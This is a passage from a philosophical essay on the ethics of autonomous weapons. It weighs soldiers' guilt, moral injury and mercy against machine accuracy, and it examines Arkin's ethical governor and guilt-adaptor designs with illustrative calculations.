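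Lim's observation doesn't apply to retrospective guilt, because a soldier who only wanted to survive may be horrified the next morning. Heller calls this "a relevant difference" between soldiers and autonomous weapons. He adds that some soldiers never feel the burden, particularly those who kill from a distance, though research on drone crews is mixed. The argument doesn't depend on every soldier feeling it. If half of them do, replacing soldiers with machines might still remove a good deal of acknowledgement from war.

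### The conscience of whoever launches the weapon

How much autonomous weapons would reduce the burden on conscience depends on the people who program or activate them. Heller argues that these people can understand the gravity of the decision and suffer for it afterwards. He concedes that they may not react as strongly as a soldier who kills at close quarters, or even as a drone operator who sees the victim on a screen. He calls that a difference of degree, and suggests that some will feel a special burden because they are responsible for such a powerful weapon.

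Williams's example of the driver supports him. Alexander imagines a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian while its owner is riding as a passenger. The software chose the manoeuvre, but the owner will probably feel responsible anyway, because it was her car and her trip. The officer who sent a weapon into the valley is more closely connected to the death there than she is to the pedestrian's, because he wanted the weapon to kill.

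So Rosert and Sauer go too far if they mean that autonomous weapons leave no individual bearing the burden. A better argument for them is that people can't feel guilty about what they don't know. The lorry driver feels the bump and sees the child, but the officer may know only that he launched a weapon and that it came back with one missile fewer. If the driver of the truck had his hands up at ten past three, the officer may never find out. An army could deal with part of this problem by requiring him to watch the weapon's recordings and read a report on everyone it killed. But it would then be choosing to make him feel the weight of the deaths, and would have to decide whether that was fair to him.

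The number of deaths presents another difficulty. Anders thought that imagination fails when one person's action kills a great many people. An officer might release a hundred small autonomous weapons at once. He could feel terrible about a single death he had read about in detail, but he would hardly feel a hundred times worse about a hundred deaths. The programmers can also tell themselves that the officer launched the weapons, and he can tell himself that they wrote the targeting rules. Heller may be right that each of them can feel guilt, but each has an excuse that the sentry at the checkpoint lacks.

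### What it costs the soldier

Even if the guilt is real and does some good, soldiers still suffer from it, sometimes for the rest of their lives. Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Alexander traces the term to the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans and found that the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) didn't explain what was ruining their lives. PTSD centres on fear, and its symptoms include flashbacks and a constant physical readiness for danger. Morally injured people suffer more from guilt, shame and alienation. They may lose their trust in others or their religious faith, drink heavily or kill themselves. Shay stressed betrayal by someone in legitimate authority, while other clinicians put more weight on what the soldier did or saw.

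Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar conclude that armies should use autonomous weapons to spare soldiers this injury. They argue, in a passage quoted by Renic and Schwarz, that the weapons could relieve people of the burden of killing even without software that can solve hard ethical problems. Paul Scharre, who wrote a well-known book on autonomous weapons, accepts that on a purely utilitarian view a world with less of this suffering would be better. But he thinks someone should bear the moral burden of war, and asks what sort of people we would be if we handed it to machines.

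The "someone" in Scharre's argument will often be a twenty-two-year-old sergeant, and seldom a minister or a voter. Sending her to kill people whom a machine could have killed just as accurately, so that the nation may feel its wars are serious, would use her as a symbol. Heller relies on the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that it is wrong to order people to take unnecessary and potentially lethal risks, even for a just aim. Strawser had bodily danger in mind, but moral injury can also end in death, so his principle seems to cover it too.

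The objection is strong against anyone who values the pain only for what it expresses. It is weaker if the prospect of pain makes soldiers more careful, because that care saves some civilians' lives, and we already ask soldiers to accept some danger for the sake of civilians. Also, not every painful response is an injury. The lorry driver ought to be shaken for a while, and perhaps to remember the child each year, but nobody benefits if he is still drinking himself to sleep ten years later. A society that wants its soldiers to take killing seriously therefore has good reason to help them recover afterwards, and to share the burden by admitting that it sent them.

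### Whether autonomy spares anyone

The charge of cruelty depends on the assumption that autonomous weapons would protect soldiers from moral injury. Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts this. He expects people to fight in teams with these machines, and argues that people may become morally "enmeshed" with the machines and feel responsible for what the machines do, especially when one kills someone unlawfully.

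Alexander draws part of his case from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who described a chimpanzee using a stick to knock down a banana. Latour treated the chimpanzee and stick as a single new actor, which he called a collective. Alexander applies the idea to a Marine and her rifle, and then to an operator and an autonomous weapon, but admits that it doesn't settle the matter. A simpler explanation for the Marine's sense of responsibility is that she aimed and fired. If that is why she feels responsible, an operator may not feel the same when the weapon finds its own target.

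Alexander also cites research on bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers named their robots, sometimes held something like a funeral when one was destroyed, and insisted that technicians repair a damaged robot rather than replace its parts. On rare occasions they risked their lives to protect one. But the soldiers were grieving for the robots, which is different from feeling guilty about what a robot has done. The attachment might even make guilt less likely, because an operator who thinks of a weapon as a teammate with a mind of its own could blame the weapon for what it did.

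His comparison with command is more convincing. A Marine company commander can't control what each of her Marines does once they are out of sight. If one of them murders a prisoner, she may still feel that the death is partly hers, because she trained him and sent him there. Officers have long felt responsible for what their subordinates choose to do, so it would be surprising if they felt nothing about killings by machines they had chosen to launch. Alexander adds that taking the final decision away from an operator may itself cause distress, especially if she is ordered to use a weapon she believes violates human dignity. Some operators may feel nothing during the war and begin to think about it only years later.

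Alexander acknowledges that his argument is theoretical. The only data he has found on new military technology and moral distress come from drone crews, who choose their targets and watch them die. Operators of autonomous weapons might do neither. He also doesn't show that autonomy wouldn't reduce the total harm. If three operators replace a platoon of thirty and all three suffer, twenty-seven people are still spared that distress. His argument does show that nobody should promise soldiers protection before anyone has studied the people who use these weapons.

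Cappuccio and his colleagues want autonomous weapons because the operators won't suffer, and Rosert and Sauer oppose them for much the same reason. If the operators do suffer, the weapons lose one of their attractions, and critics can no longer object that the killing weighs on nobody's conscience.

The officer in the valley could then end up much like Eatherly. A week after the attack, he watches the recording and sees the driver's raised hands. He has to live with guilt that could not have saved the driver, since the weapon fired without his input. A drone crew who fired on the same man might suffer just as much, but they would have had a chance to see his hands before firing.

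## The argument that empathy makes mercy possible

### The German at Anzio and the girl with the goats

The truck driver had a legal right to be spared because he was surrendering, but a German soldier who wandered across the British line of fire at Anzio, in Italy, one morning in the Second World War had no such right. Raleigh Trevelyan, a British soldier, wrote in his diary that the sun had just risen, birds were singing, and the German seemed to have forgotten the war, much as Trevelyan and his companions had. When one of them, Viner, asked whether to shoot, Trevelyan had to decide quickly and told him to scare the man away. Sergeant Chesteron complained that they should have killed the German, because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

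Michael Walzer discusses this story with four others from soldiers' memoirs and letters. He calls such enemies "naked soldiers", though the German at Anzio was in uniform. In another of the stories, Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German. Walzer thinks it would have been legal and justified for all these men to fire. He regards their refusals as acts of kindness, in which a soldier does less than the rules permit. Trevelyan took only a few seconds to show this kind of mercy.

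In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre recalls that in the spring of 2004, while he was serving in Afghanistan, a farmer spotted his sniper team hiding on a mountain near the Pakistani border. A girl of five or six then came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the soldiers. They heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats, but later realised that it came from a radio. She was reporting their position to Taliban fighters, who arrived soon after she left. Scharre writes that the law would have allowed the team to kill her, since it sets no minimum age and she was taking part in the fighting, but that killing her would have been wrong. He adds that a machine programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants would have attacked her.

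Drone Wars' *Book review* (2018) retells this as the story of a squad that moved away because its members knew it would be wrong to kill a child. In Scharre's own account, the girl left first, the soldiers fought the men she had called, and they withdrew because a hostile-looking crowd was gathering, not to avoid killing her. When they later discussed what they would do differently next time, nobody raised the idea of shooting her. Scharre remarks that no one needed to appeal to empathy.

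The soldiers shared a conviction so firm that they didn't need to discuss it, and a programmer who shares it can write it as an instruction never to attack small children. The weapon would have to recognise a child, but it wouldn't have to feel anything for her. The Anzio case is much harder to program, because nobody drafting rules of engagement would think of exempting men who are enjoying a sunrise. But few people would have condemned Viner for shooting the German, though most would condemn a soldier who shot the girl. Having a person there therefore matters more in the case where sparing the target was optional.

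### The freedom not to fire

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, thinks human agency matters here because a person can refuse to carry out an order, an option he considers worth preserving. Soldiers have often refused orders to engage an enemy. Once an autonomous weapon has selected a target, it will attack, and nobody is present to revise the decision to kill.

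Leveringhaus accepts that an enemy combatant has no right not to be killed. But he thinks rights are not all that matters morally, since pity, empathy or mercy can give someone a good reason not to do what he is entitled to do. In an earlier essay, which Heller quotes, Leveringhaus wrote that the enemy in a soldier's sights is still "a fellow human being with one life to live".

The freedom not to fire lets a soldier correct mistakes as well as show mercy. A soldier who lowers her rifle because an object that looked like a gun turns out to be a broom has corrected a mistake, and a weapon with good enough sensors might do the same. Leveringhaus's argument depends on cases of mercy, in which the soldier has identified the target correctly and still doesn't shoot.

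The freedom seems worth little if nobody ever uses it. In a passage that Heller cites, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the aircraft's commander could in principle have been merciful, when there was no real prospect that he would be. Leveringhaus answers a similar worry by saying that even a pilot at high altitude has to decide whether to press the button. He also concedes that someone supervising an autonomous weapon may have almost no chance to override it. In that case, he says, the unsupervised weapon is less distinctive than it seemed, and many accepted weapons are more troubling than people suppose. His position is consistent, and it makes the value of the freedom depend on how real the chance of refusing is.

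Leveringhaus makes a larger concession that, since nobody owes the enemy mercy, saving enough lives could justify replacing soldiers with machines. He claims only that something is lost when machines replace soldiers, and that advocates of the weapons must show that the gain is large enough. Heyns would not have accepted this trade. In the case of the town, where the machine kills fewer civilians than the human crew, Leveringhaus can choose the machine and still regret that no fighter there had a chance of being spared.

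### Someone to appeal to

Heyns looked at the same loss from the target's side. In a remark that Heller takes from Birnbacher, Heyns said that the most offensive part of being killed by a machine is losing the hope of "some kind of mercy or reprieve". He said there is no higher appeal and no prospect of human empathy.

The German at Anzio had no such hope, because he didn't know anyone was aiming at him. People under artillery fire may hope desperately, but the gunners can't see or hear them. An appeal for mercy needs a target who knows he is under attack and an attacker who can perceive him. A target who drops his weapon and raises his hands is surrendering, and the law already protects him. That leaves a fairly narrow set of cases. One would be a wounded man in a ditch, his rifle still within reach, with a small armed drone hovering above him. He shakes his head at the camera and holds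 up a photograph of his children. He has a slight chance if a pilot is watching, but none if the drone is autonomous.

If a targeted man wrongly believes that a pilot is watching, he has all the hope that Heyns wanted for him, but it does him no good. It would be odd to say that the army had wronged him less because he was deceived. The main thing that matters to him is his chance of being spared, which depends on how often people in the pilot's position show mercy.

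### Reading fear and caring about it

A soldier needs some empathy to see that a man is frightened, about to surrender, or grieving at a funeral. On another patrol in Afghanistan, Scharre followed a young man with goats who had gone out of sight among the rocks, and found him crouching about seventy-five metres away with his back turned. The man might have been holding a rifle or a radio. Scharre aimed, worked out the range and wind, and heard him talking. After a while he realised that the man was singing, to the goats or to himself, which people don't usually do when reporting a position by radio. Scharre watched a little longer and left. Understanding what the man was doing gave him good reason to think the man was a civilian, whom the law protects.

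Compassion moves someone to hold fire when the law doesn't require it. Viner could probably see as well as Trevelyan that the German was enjoying the morning, but he asked in an expressionless voice about shooting him, while Trevelyan didn't want the man dead.

A machine might recognise emotion without being moved by it. Scharre notes that neural networks have made startling advances in recognising faces and sensing human emotions. A weapon could learn to detect a terrified expression or the sound of mourning, but its response would depend on its instructions. An army could program it to hold fire when it detects panic, or to target panicking men because they are easier to kill.

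In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge, retired US Army colonel Anthony Pfaff argues that a machine can't put itself in someone's position and get reasons from doing so. A human judge can ask whether she would have done the same in the defendant's circumstances, and her answer may give her a new reason to be lenient. Pfaff writes that autonomous weapons may learn to detect many relevant facts about a target but would still consider only reasons to harm him.

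That last claim is too strong, since a program can easily include conditions that stop it from firing. It is harder to provide for reasons that nobody listed in advance. Even then, a weapon running a language model trained on thousands of war memoirs might identify a man's pleasure in the sunrise as a reason to spare him. It would not need to care about him to do so, and the German would be just as glad to be spared by an imitation of empathy. But its makers would have to decide whether they wanted a weapon that sometimes let lawful targets go. Most armies would presumably remove that tendency, though they have never been able to remove it completely from soldiers.

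### Whether the law requires compassion

Asaro, quoted by Heller, claims that the law of war explicitly requires combatants "to apply compassion and judgement". If he is right, a weapon without compassion could not comply with the law, however accurate it was.

Heller replies that this is plainly wrong. Soldiers may never intentionally kill protected civilians, so compassion could make a legal difference only by requiring them to spare enemy combatants. But no treaty or customary rule requires a soldier to spare a combatant who is not hors de combat, so sparing one is an ethical decision. Leveringhaus opposes Heller on the ethics but agrees that holding fire is not obligatory.

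Heller is right about the German at Anzio, but he gives too little attention to proportionality, which concerns civilians whom nobody intends to kill. A person who cared nothing for those civilians might misjudge how many deaths would be excessive. This is a weaker claim than Asaro's, because the rule requires a reasonable judgement, and a commander could reach one without feeling anything for the civilians or fail to reach one despite grieving for them.

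Asaro's side can also appeal to the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The First Additional Protocol contains a modern version. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch has argued that such weapons fail the standards of humanity and public conscience, because they lack compassion and much of the public opposes them.

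Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. Some read it as a reminder that customary law still binds states where no treaty applies. Others use it to interpret unclear rules. The boldest reading treats humanity and public conscience as sources of law themselves, so a weapon could be unlawful before any treaty banned it. Opponents can answer that the existing rules on attacks already cover autonomous weapons, so the clause has no gap to fill. Public conscience is also hard to establish, for much the same reasons that weakened Sparrow's argument from revulsion.

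Even the boldest reading of the clause wouldn't have obliged Viner to hold his fire. If it protected every enemy who posed no immediate threat, snipers would have been breaking the law for more than a century, but states have not treated them as criminals. The clause is more useful for arguing that states should not use a certain kind of weapon at all than for showing that soldiers owe mercy to particular people.

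States could write more mercy into the law. Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army in the American Civil War forbade soldiers to fire on sentries and outposts except to drive them in. Walzer doubts that such broad protections can last, because they favour the larger and better-equipped army and the weaker side will not accept them. But a machine might follow a rule about sentries as well as a soldier. The more mercy the law required, the weaker mercy would become as a reason to have a person decide whether to fire.

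### How much mercy there is to lose

Heller has several ethical objections to relying on compassion, and they don't depend on his reading of the law. His first is about distance. A soldier looking into an enemy's eyes may relent, but compassion is irrelevant to bomber and rocket crews who never see the people they kill. Heller thinks it matters barely more to a drone operator, who sees people as moving smudges on a screen.

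This argument works well against the objection that autonomous missiles lack mercy, since the crews they replace had little opportunity to show any. It works less well for armed patrol robots and border guns, which would replace people who can see faces. Drone operators are somewhere in between. Accounts of drone crews suggest that some are distressed by what they watch, and if so, they must see more than indistinct shapes at least some of the time.

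Heller also argues that compassion can't prevent accidental killing, which is the most common way for civilians to die in combat. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that puts the figure for Afghanistan at half. A soldier who sincerely believes that a farmer is a fighter won't spare him for being a farmer. But caring about the person in one's sights can affect how long one looks before deciding what he is. Scharre kept listening to the man with the goats, and later wrote that he hadn't wanted to get it wrong. Concern for a stranger may have contributed to his accuracy, though so may good training. (Whether soldiers would refuse unlawful orders to kill civilians is a separate matter.)

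Heller then says that mercy towards combatants is rare, because nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law entitles them to. The source he cites reports that about 90 per cent of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy. That figure doesn't measure how often soldiers are merciful, because a man who fires in one battle may let someone go in the next. Walzer points out that none of his five authors was a soldier who never fired. George Orwell couldn't bring himself to shoot a half-dressed Fascist who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. He thought such things happened all the time in war, but Walzer doesn't know what evidence Orwell had. Graves's story does support Heller, because Graves's reluctance didn't save the German in the bath from the sergeant beside Graves, who was willing to shoot.

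Sergeant Chesteron's complaint raises the further objection that the men who spared the German accepted a risk on behalf of everyone else in their trenches. Heller adds that the man might later have executed prisoners or murdered Jews, and that if enough soldiers refused to kill lawful targets, their side would lose. That would be a disaster if their side were defending itself against aggression. Mercy therefore does little harm only as long as it stays rare, and Heller thinks rare mercy can't count for much as an argument against autonomous weapons.

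Nobody at Anzio could have known what the German would do next. In a large war far more soldiers serve than die, so the average soldier kills fewer than one enemy, though a man at the front is more dangerous than average. Walzer suspects that an ordinary soldier mostly hides, is frightened and hopes to survive. Trevelyan had to weigh this uncertain danger against the certain death of a man who was threatening nobody at that moment. Reasonable people could decide either way. Leveringhaus doesn't claim that soldiers should always be merciful, and he says it may be wrong to spare members of a genocidal militia who are about to commit a massacre.

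Heller is right that rare mercy can't outweigh a large reduction in civilian deaths. But a small chance of being spared still matters to the person who has it. Pfaff overlooks this when he concludes that precise machines can show respect even without a human decision. He relies on the political theorist Arthur Applbaum's principle that a policy counts as acting for a person's sake if it sometimes benefits him and never makes him worse off. More precise weapons would meet this standard for civilians if they never put any of them at greater risk. But the German at Anzio would have been worse off facing a machine programmed to kill him, because Viner let him live.

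### Whom soldiers feel for

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing other people's feelings is a poor guide to treating them well. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which shows one person vividly and leaves everyone around him in the dark. We empathize most readily with people who are near us, attractive or like ourselves. Our empathy also doesn't grow reliably with the number of people suffering, so one suffering child can move us more than a thousand. And empathy can make us cruel, because feeling a victim's pain makes us want to hurt whoever caused it. Bloom instead recommends compassion guided by reason, where compassion means caring about people without having to feel what they feel.

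Walzer's stories fit Bloom's complaint well. Trevelyan spared a man who was doing what he and his friends had been doing. Orwell saw someone "similar to yourself". The Italian lieutenant Emilio Lussu had an Austrian officer in his sights, saw him light a cigarette, wanted one himself, and found he couldn't fire. In each case the soldier recognised himself in the enemy. An enemy whose face, clothes and prayers were strange to him might have been shot while doing something equally harmless. Later experiments bear on how strong this bias is, but soldiers have good reason to suspect it in themselves.

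One response is that unequal mercy is better than none. If soldiers spare some enemies because they look familiar, a weapon that spares nobody removes the unfairness only by killing those men too, which doesn't help the others. That seems correct as long as the bias affects only whom soldiers spare, but it doesn't answer Bloom's point about cruelty. A soldier who feels intensely for a dead friend may treat the next prisoner more harshly as a result, and that prisoner would be better off if the soldier felt less.

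The law lecturer Joanna Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, defends emotion in military judgement while granting that it can lead to revenge killings and calculated cruelty. She argues that people need emotions to reason flexibly about morality and to notice nuance. She thinks empathy and caution restrain violence, especially where it is hard to tell who is a civilian or what harm would be excessive. She would accept military AI only to assist the people who make the decisions. In her view, reducing human input can't solve the problems of the human condition, so armies should protect and enrich whatever humanity remains on the battlefield.

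Wilson argues persuasively that empathy helps soldiers understand a situation. Scharre could tell that a man singing to his goats was probably not reporting on him, and a soldier with no feeling for how people behave when they think they are alone might have missed this. She is less persuasive about restraint, because she lists the good and bad effects of emotion without showing that the good outweigh the bad. Bloom could also accept much of what she says about caution and still want soldiers to rely less on fellow feeling. Armies have often prepared soldiers to kill by teaching them to see the enemy as less than human, and Wilson doesn't explain how an army would instead enrich its soldiers' compassion for people who look and live differently from them.

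## The argument that weapons without emotions would kill fewer people wrongly

### What fear and exhaustion do to soldiers

Soldiers feel fear, anger and exhaustion as well as compassion, and some people defend autonomous weapons because a machine feels none of these. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed in a 2009 book that such weapons could eventually behave more humanely in battle than people do. Heller agrees, and he bases much of his case on psychological research.

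In one study he cites, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. In another, soldiers who had spent 49 minutes on a mentally tiring task were 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. Researchers found that simulated combat with little sleep and in harsh weather impaired the thinking of American Rangers and Navy SEALs more than alcohol would have. In a further experiment, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. Their error rate nearly doubled, to almost 20 per cent, when the experimenters made them anxious.

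People also misjudge what they see because of what they expect. Heller gives the example of the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan. The attackers noticed an arch like one at a nearby Taliban base and took it as confirmation that they had found the base, although arches are common in the region. He doubts that training can do much about this. In a simulation of naval air defence, officers gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions, and experienced officers did so as much as trainees.

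The police experiment bears directly on wrongful killing, since shooting someone who is surrendering is wrongful. Heller also reports that a quarter of 2,000 American soldiers could not hit six targets out of ten in a combat simulation. This is less relevant, because a soldier who misses may hit nobody, and a guided weapon can improve her aim without choosing her targets.

A machine doesn't get frightened, and Heyns granted that it doesn't need to fire to save itself. If it waits too long to fire, the army loses only a robot. Arkin adds that robots could report violations they observe, and that their presence alone might make the soldiers around them behave better.

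If machines became better than soldiers at sparing civilians, armies might have a duty to use them. Heller finds that duty in the First Additional Protocol, which requires constant care to spare the civilian population. Even Heyns wrote in 2013 that such a duty could exist.

### Comparing expected wrongful deaths

Arkin and Heller are making a comparison, which can be set out as a short calculation. Take one kind of mission, such as attacking military vehicles near villages. Count a death as wrongful if the victim was a civilian whom the attacker killed on purpose, by misidentification or in an attack with excessive civilian harm, or a fighter who was hors de combat. Then:

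expected wrongful deaths = number of attacks × chance that an attack kills someone wrongfully × average number of wrongful deaths in such an attack

For that mission, the argument succeeds if the result is lower for the weapon than for the people who would otherwise do the job.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks, that 3 per cent of these kill someone wrongfully, and that two people die each time. That makes 60 wrongful deaths. A weapon that goes wrong in only 1 per cent of attacks would cause 20. But an army that no longer risks its own soldiers might attack four times as often, and then the weapon would cause 80. (The extra attacks might also shorten the war, which this calculation leaves out.)

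Heller's studies concern the second quantity, the chance of a wrongful killing, and only for people. They show that stress and fatigue raise this chance, but not how high it is on any real mission. Marta Bo, a lawyer whose reply Heller quotes, notes the lack of statistics on human targeting errors. The weapon's error rate will depend on the model, the mission and the surroundings, so there is no single figure for it. Either people or weapons could cause more deaths per bad attack, because an enraged platoon may kill a whole village, while a faulty program may repeat one mistake in every copy until somebody notices. How often armies would attack depends on governments and can't be measured in a laboratory.

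Wrongful killings also have several causes. Some soldiers kill civilians by mistake, some out of rage, and some because a superior told them to. A weapon without emotions should end the killings out of rage and may reduce the mistakes, but it would not by itself reduce the killings that superiors order.

### A governor between the software and the gun

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes software meant to keep a weapon within the law. One part, the ethical governor, is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the program that proposes attacks and the hardware that fires, and checks each proposal.

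The governor first checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot can look again from somewhere else. The governor then checks a list of prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if any one applies. Next it checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack, and if they don't, the robot holds its fire. Finally it searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If no combination is proportionate, the robot does not attack. When a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot alerts friendly forces to take him prisoner.

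Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in a simulation based loosely on a real event. An armed drone found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The control program proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural landmark.

A soldier might have spared the same men because they were mourning. She could have done so even if they had been burying their friend in an open field, where the rule about landmarks would not have applied. Arkin and his co-authors concede that their design has no direct way to include compassion. They contend that a robot that strictly follows the law still shows compassion because the law already contains a good deal of it, but in that case the compassion belongs to the people who drafted the law.

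The design also makes the large assumption that the robot can identify targets correctly, though mistaken identity accounts for so many civilian deaths. The authors acknowledge that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations, but they expected machines to surpass people eventually. Even with a perfect set of rules, a governor will approve an attack on a wedding if the sensor data wrongly identifies it as a meeting of fighters.

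### How the guilt value works

The second part of the software, the ethical adaptor, responds to harm that the robot has already done. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin explains that he modelled guilt because psychologists credit it with producing constructive change. Unlike shame, guilt concerns a particular act, so it gives people a reason to act differently next time without making them condemn themselves altogether.

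Before firing, the robot estimates how much harm the attack will do to civilians, civilian buildings and friendly troops. Afterwards it works out the actual harm from its own sensors and reports from people on the ground. If the actual harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set tolerance, the adaptor raises a number that stands for guilt. Criticism from human operators can also raise it.

Arkin and colleagues adapted their formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. They use it to calculate an amount of guilt instead of a probability:

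increase in guilt = *a* × (*B* − *θ*)

*B* measures how bad the result was, as a weighted sum of friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the importance of the target allowed, and excess damage to civilian buildings, plus an amount for operators' criticism. *θ* is a threshold set for each robot before the mission. *a* is between 0 and 1, and is lower for more important missions.

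The total can only rise during a mission. Each class of weapon has its own limit, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. When the total passes that limit, the class switches off until the mission ends. At the maximum, the robot cannot use any weapons until people have reviewed what happened, though it can continue reconnaissance. An operator may override the lock, but must explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review.

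In an example with invented numbers, a robot carries bombs, missiles and a gun, with limits of 30, 60 and 100. *a* is 0.5, *θ* is zero and nobody criticises the robot. Each civilian death adds 2 to *B*, each death beyond the permitted number adds a further 20, and each unit of excess damage to buildings adds 10. The robot expects no civilian harm from any of its attacks, and the targets are not important enough to permit any.

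| Weapon used | Harm found afterwards | Increase in guilt | Total | Weapons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 1 civilian dead, 1 unit of damage | 0.5 × (2 + 20 + 10) = 16 | 16 | Bombs, missiles, gun |
| Bomb | 2 civilians dead | 0.5 × (4 + 40) = 22 | 38 | Missiles, gun |
| Missile | 3 civilians dead, 2 units of damage | 0.5 × (6 + 60 + 20) = 43 | 81 | Gun |
| Gun | 2 civilians dead | 0.5 × (4 + 40) = 22 | 103 | None |

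The robot has killed eight civilians by the time it stops. Lower limits would have stopped it sooner, so the outcome depends heavily on who sets them. The importance the commander assigns to the mission also matters. With *a* at 0.25, the same four attacks would have brought the total to only 51.5, and the robot would still have its missiles and its gun.

Arkin and colleagues describe a simulated attack in which a bomb unexpectedly kills two civilians and badly damages a building, which adds 57.75 to a scale that ends at 100. They stress that their numbers are arbitrary, but they gave friendly casualties an infinite weight, so one dead comrade would disable every weapon at once. Each civilian death had a basic weight of 1, and deaths beyond those permitted had a weight of 50. Somebody has to choose such weights, and an army would probably also give its own soldiers' deaths more weight than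 civilian deaths.

### Guilt, error correction or a fuse

Arkin and colleagues say in a footnote that "guilt" refers only to the value of a variable, and they don't claim that the robot feels anything. This doesn't settle whether the variable serves the same function in the robot as guilt does in people.

The adaptor does some of what guilt does. Its guilt value rises after a particular act, responds to other people's criticism, and leaves the robot more restrained than before. But if an attack kills exactly the five civilians the robot expected it to kill, the value doesn't change unless an operator complains, because it responds only to unexpected harm. A decent commander would be troubled by five deaths he had foreseen, even if he was right to order the attack. The adaptor also doesn't restrain the robot before the first death, as the prospect of guilt might restrain a soldier. That restraint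 has to come from the governor's estimate of harm.

The adaptor isn't a very good form of error correction either. Correcting an error requires finding out why the estimate was wrong and fixing it, but the adaptor only takes away the bombs. That helps if the blast was larger than expected, but not if the robot has mistaken farmers for fighters, because it can still kill them with a gun. It may then record the dead farmers as dead fighters, in which case the guilt value never rises. Multiplying the value by something that depends on the mission's importance is also strange, since the estimate was equally wrong whether or not the mission mattered.

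The adaptor is more like a fuse, shutting the weapon off after it has done too much harm and leaving somebody else to find the fault. Armies would do well to put one in any autonomous weapon they build, because it would act automatically, whereas a sergeant who has mistakenly killed three civilians keeps her rifle unless somebody decides to take it away.

*Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* uses Arkin's design as an example of a system that falls short of moral autonomy. It argues that moral emotions need a motivational component. Arkin's robot doesn't want its bombs, so it loses nothing it cares about when they switch off. This is a serious shortcoming for anyone who thinks that killing should weigh on someone's conscience, but it doesn't change the number of deaths, and the argument from accuracy is only about that number.

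That argument depends more on whether armies would install such software. Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006. Communications of the ACM later reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Department of Defense intended to use his system. Arkin himself says autonomous robots appeal to militaries for their speed, lower cost, range, endurance and precision. An army could buy a robot for those reasons and leave out the governor, in which case the robot would still be free of anger but would lack the rules that were supposed to make it humane.

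### Atrocities that needed no anger

Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that many of the worst atrocities were systematic. The people who organised them did not have to be in a rage, and the people who carried them out often had routine jobs to do. During the Second World War the SS turned to gas partly because shooting people at close range distressed the men who did it. A method that aroused less feeling allowed the killing to go on. (Those men had already shot a great many people, so their distress was not much of a restraint.)

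Renic and Schwarz fear that autonomous weapons would encourage killing of this kind by reducing victims to items to be processed. In their reply to Heller, they warn of what can follow when people surrender their agency to "systematic and anonymizing processes of violence". The campaign group Article 36, which introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", argues more specifically that many war crimes are committed as a matter of policy, and that obedient machines would carry out such policies.

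None of this refutes the claim that weapons without anger would commit no crimes of anger, but it does show that such crimes are only part of the total, and possibly not the largest part. As evidence against human soldiers, Heller cites a count of twenty places where more than 1,000 civilians a year die in deliberate killings. But killing on that scale usually requires orders, or at least commanders who tolerate it, so most of those deaths would probably have happened even with weapons without anger.

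### Who would disobey

A soldier can refuse to carry out a massacre. In a passage that Heller quotes, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a weapon unable to make moral judgements "cannot resist an immoral order in the way that a human soldier might".

Heller answers that programmers could build in a rule against attacking anyone the weapon has classified as a civilian, and prevent commanders from overriding it. Arkin's design would require permission from two people to change its permanent rules. Heller thinks such a weapon would improve on soldiers, who can disobey illegal orders but seem far more likely to carry them out.

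American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, in March 1968. Some of the men refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of fleeing villagers and had the group flown to safety. But many soldiers did shoot, and a robot with a fixed rule against firing on small children would have behaved better than they did.

The soldiers had been led to expect, however, that anyone still in the village would be an enemy. An officer who can tell a weapon that a village contains only enemies doesn't need to change its rules, because it will no longer classify the villagers as civilians. Thompson could see from the air that the soldiers' expectation was false. A weapon might manage this too, but only if its makers let its observations overrule its commander's description, and many commanders would not want that.

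Built-in rules protect civilians best against crimes by junior soldiers. A lock that needs two keys, for example, would stop a lieutenant intent on murder, but not a government that holds both keys. A soldier's refusal matters most against crimes that come from the top.

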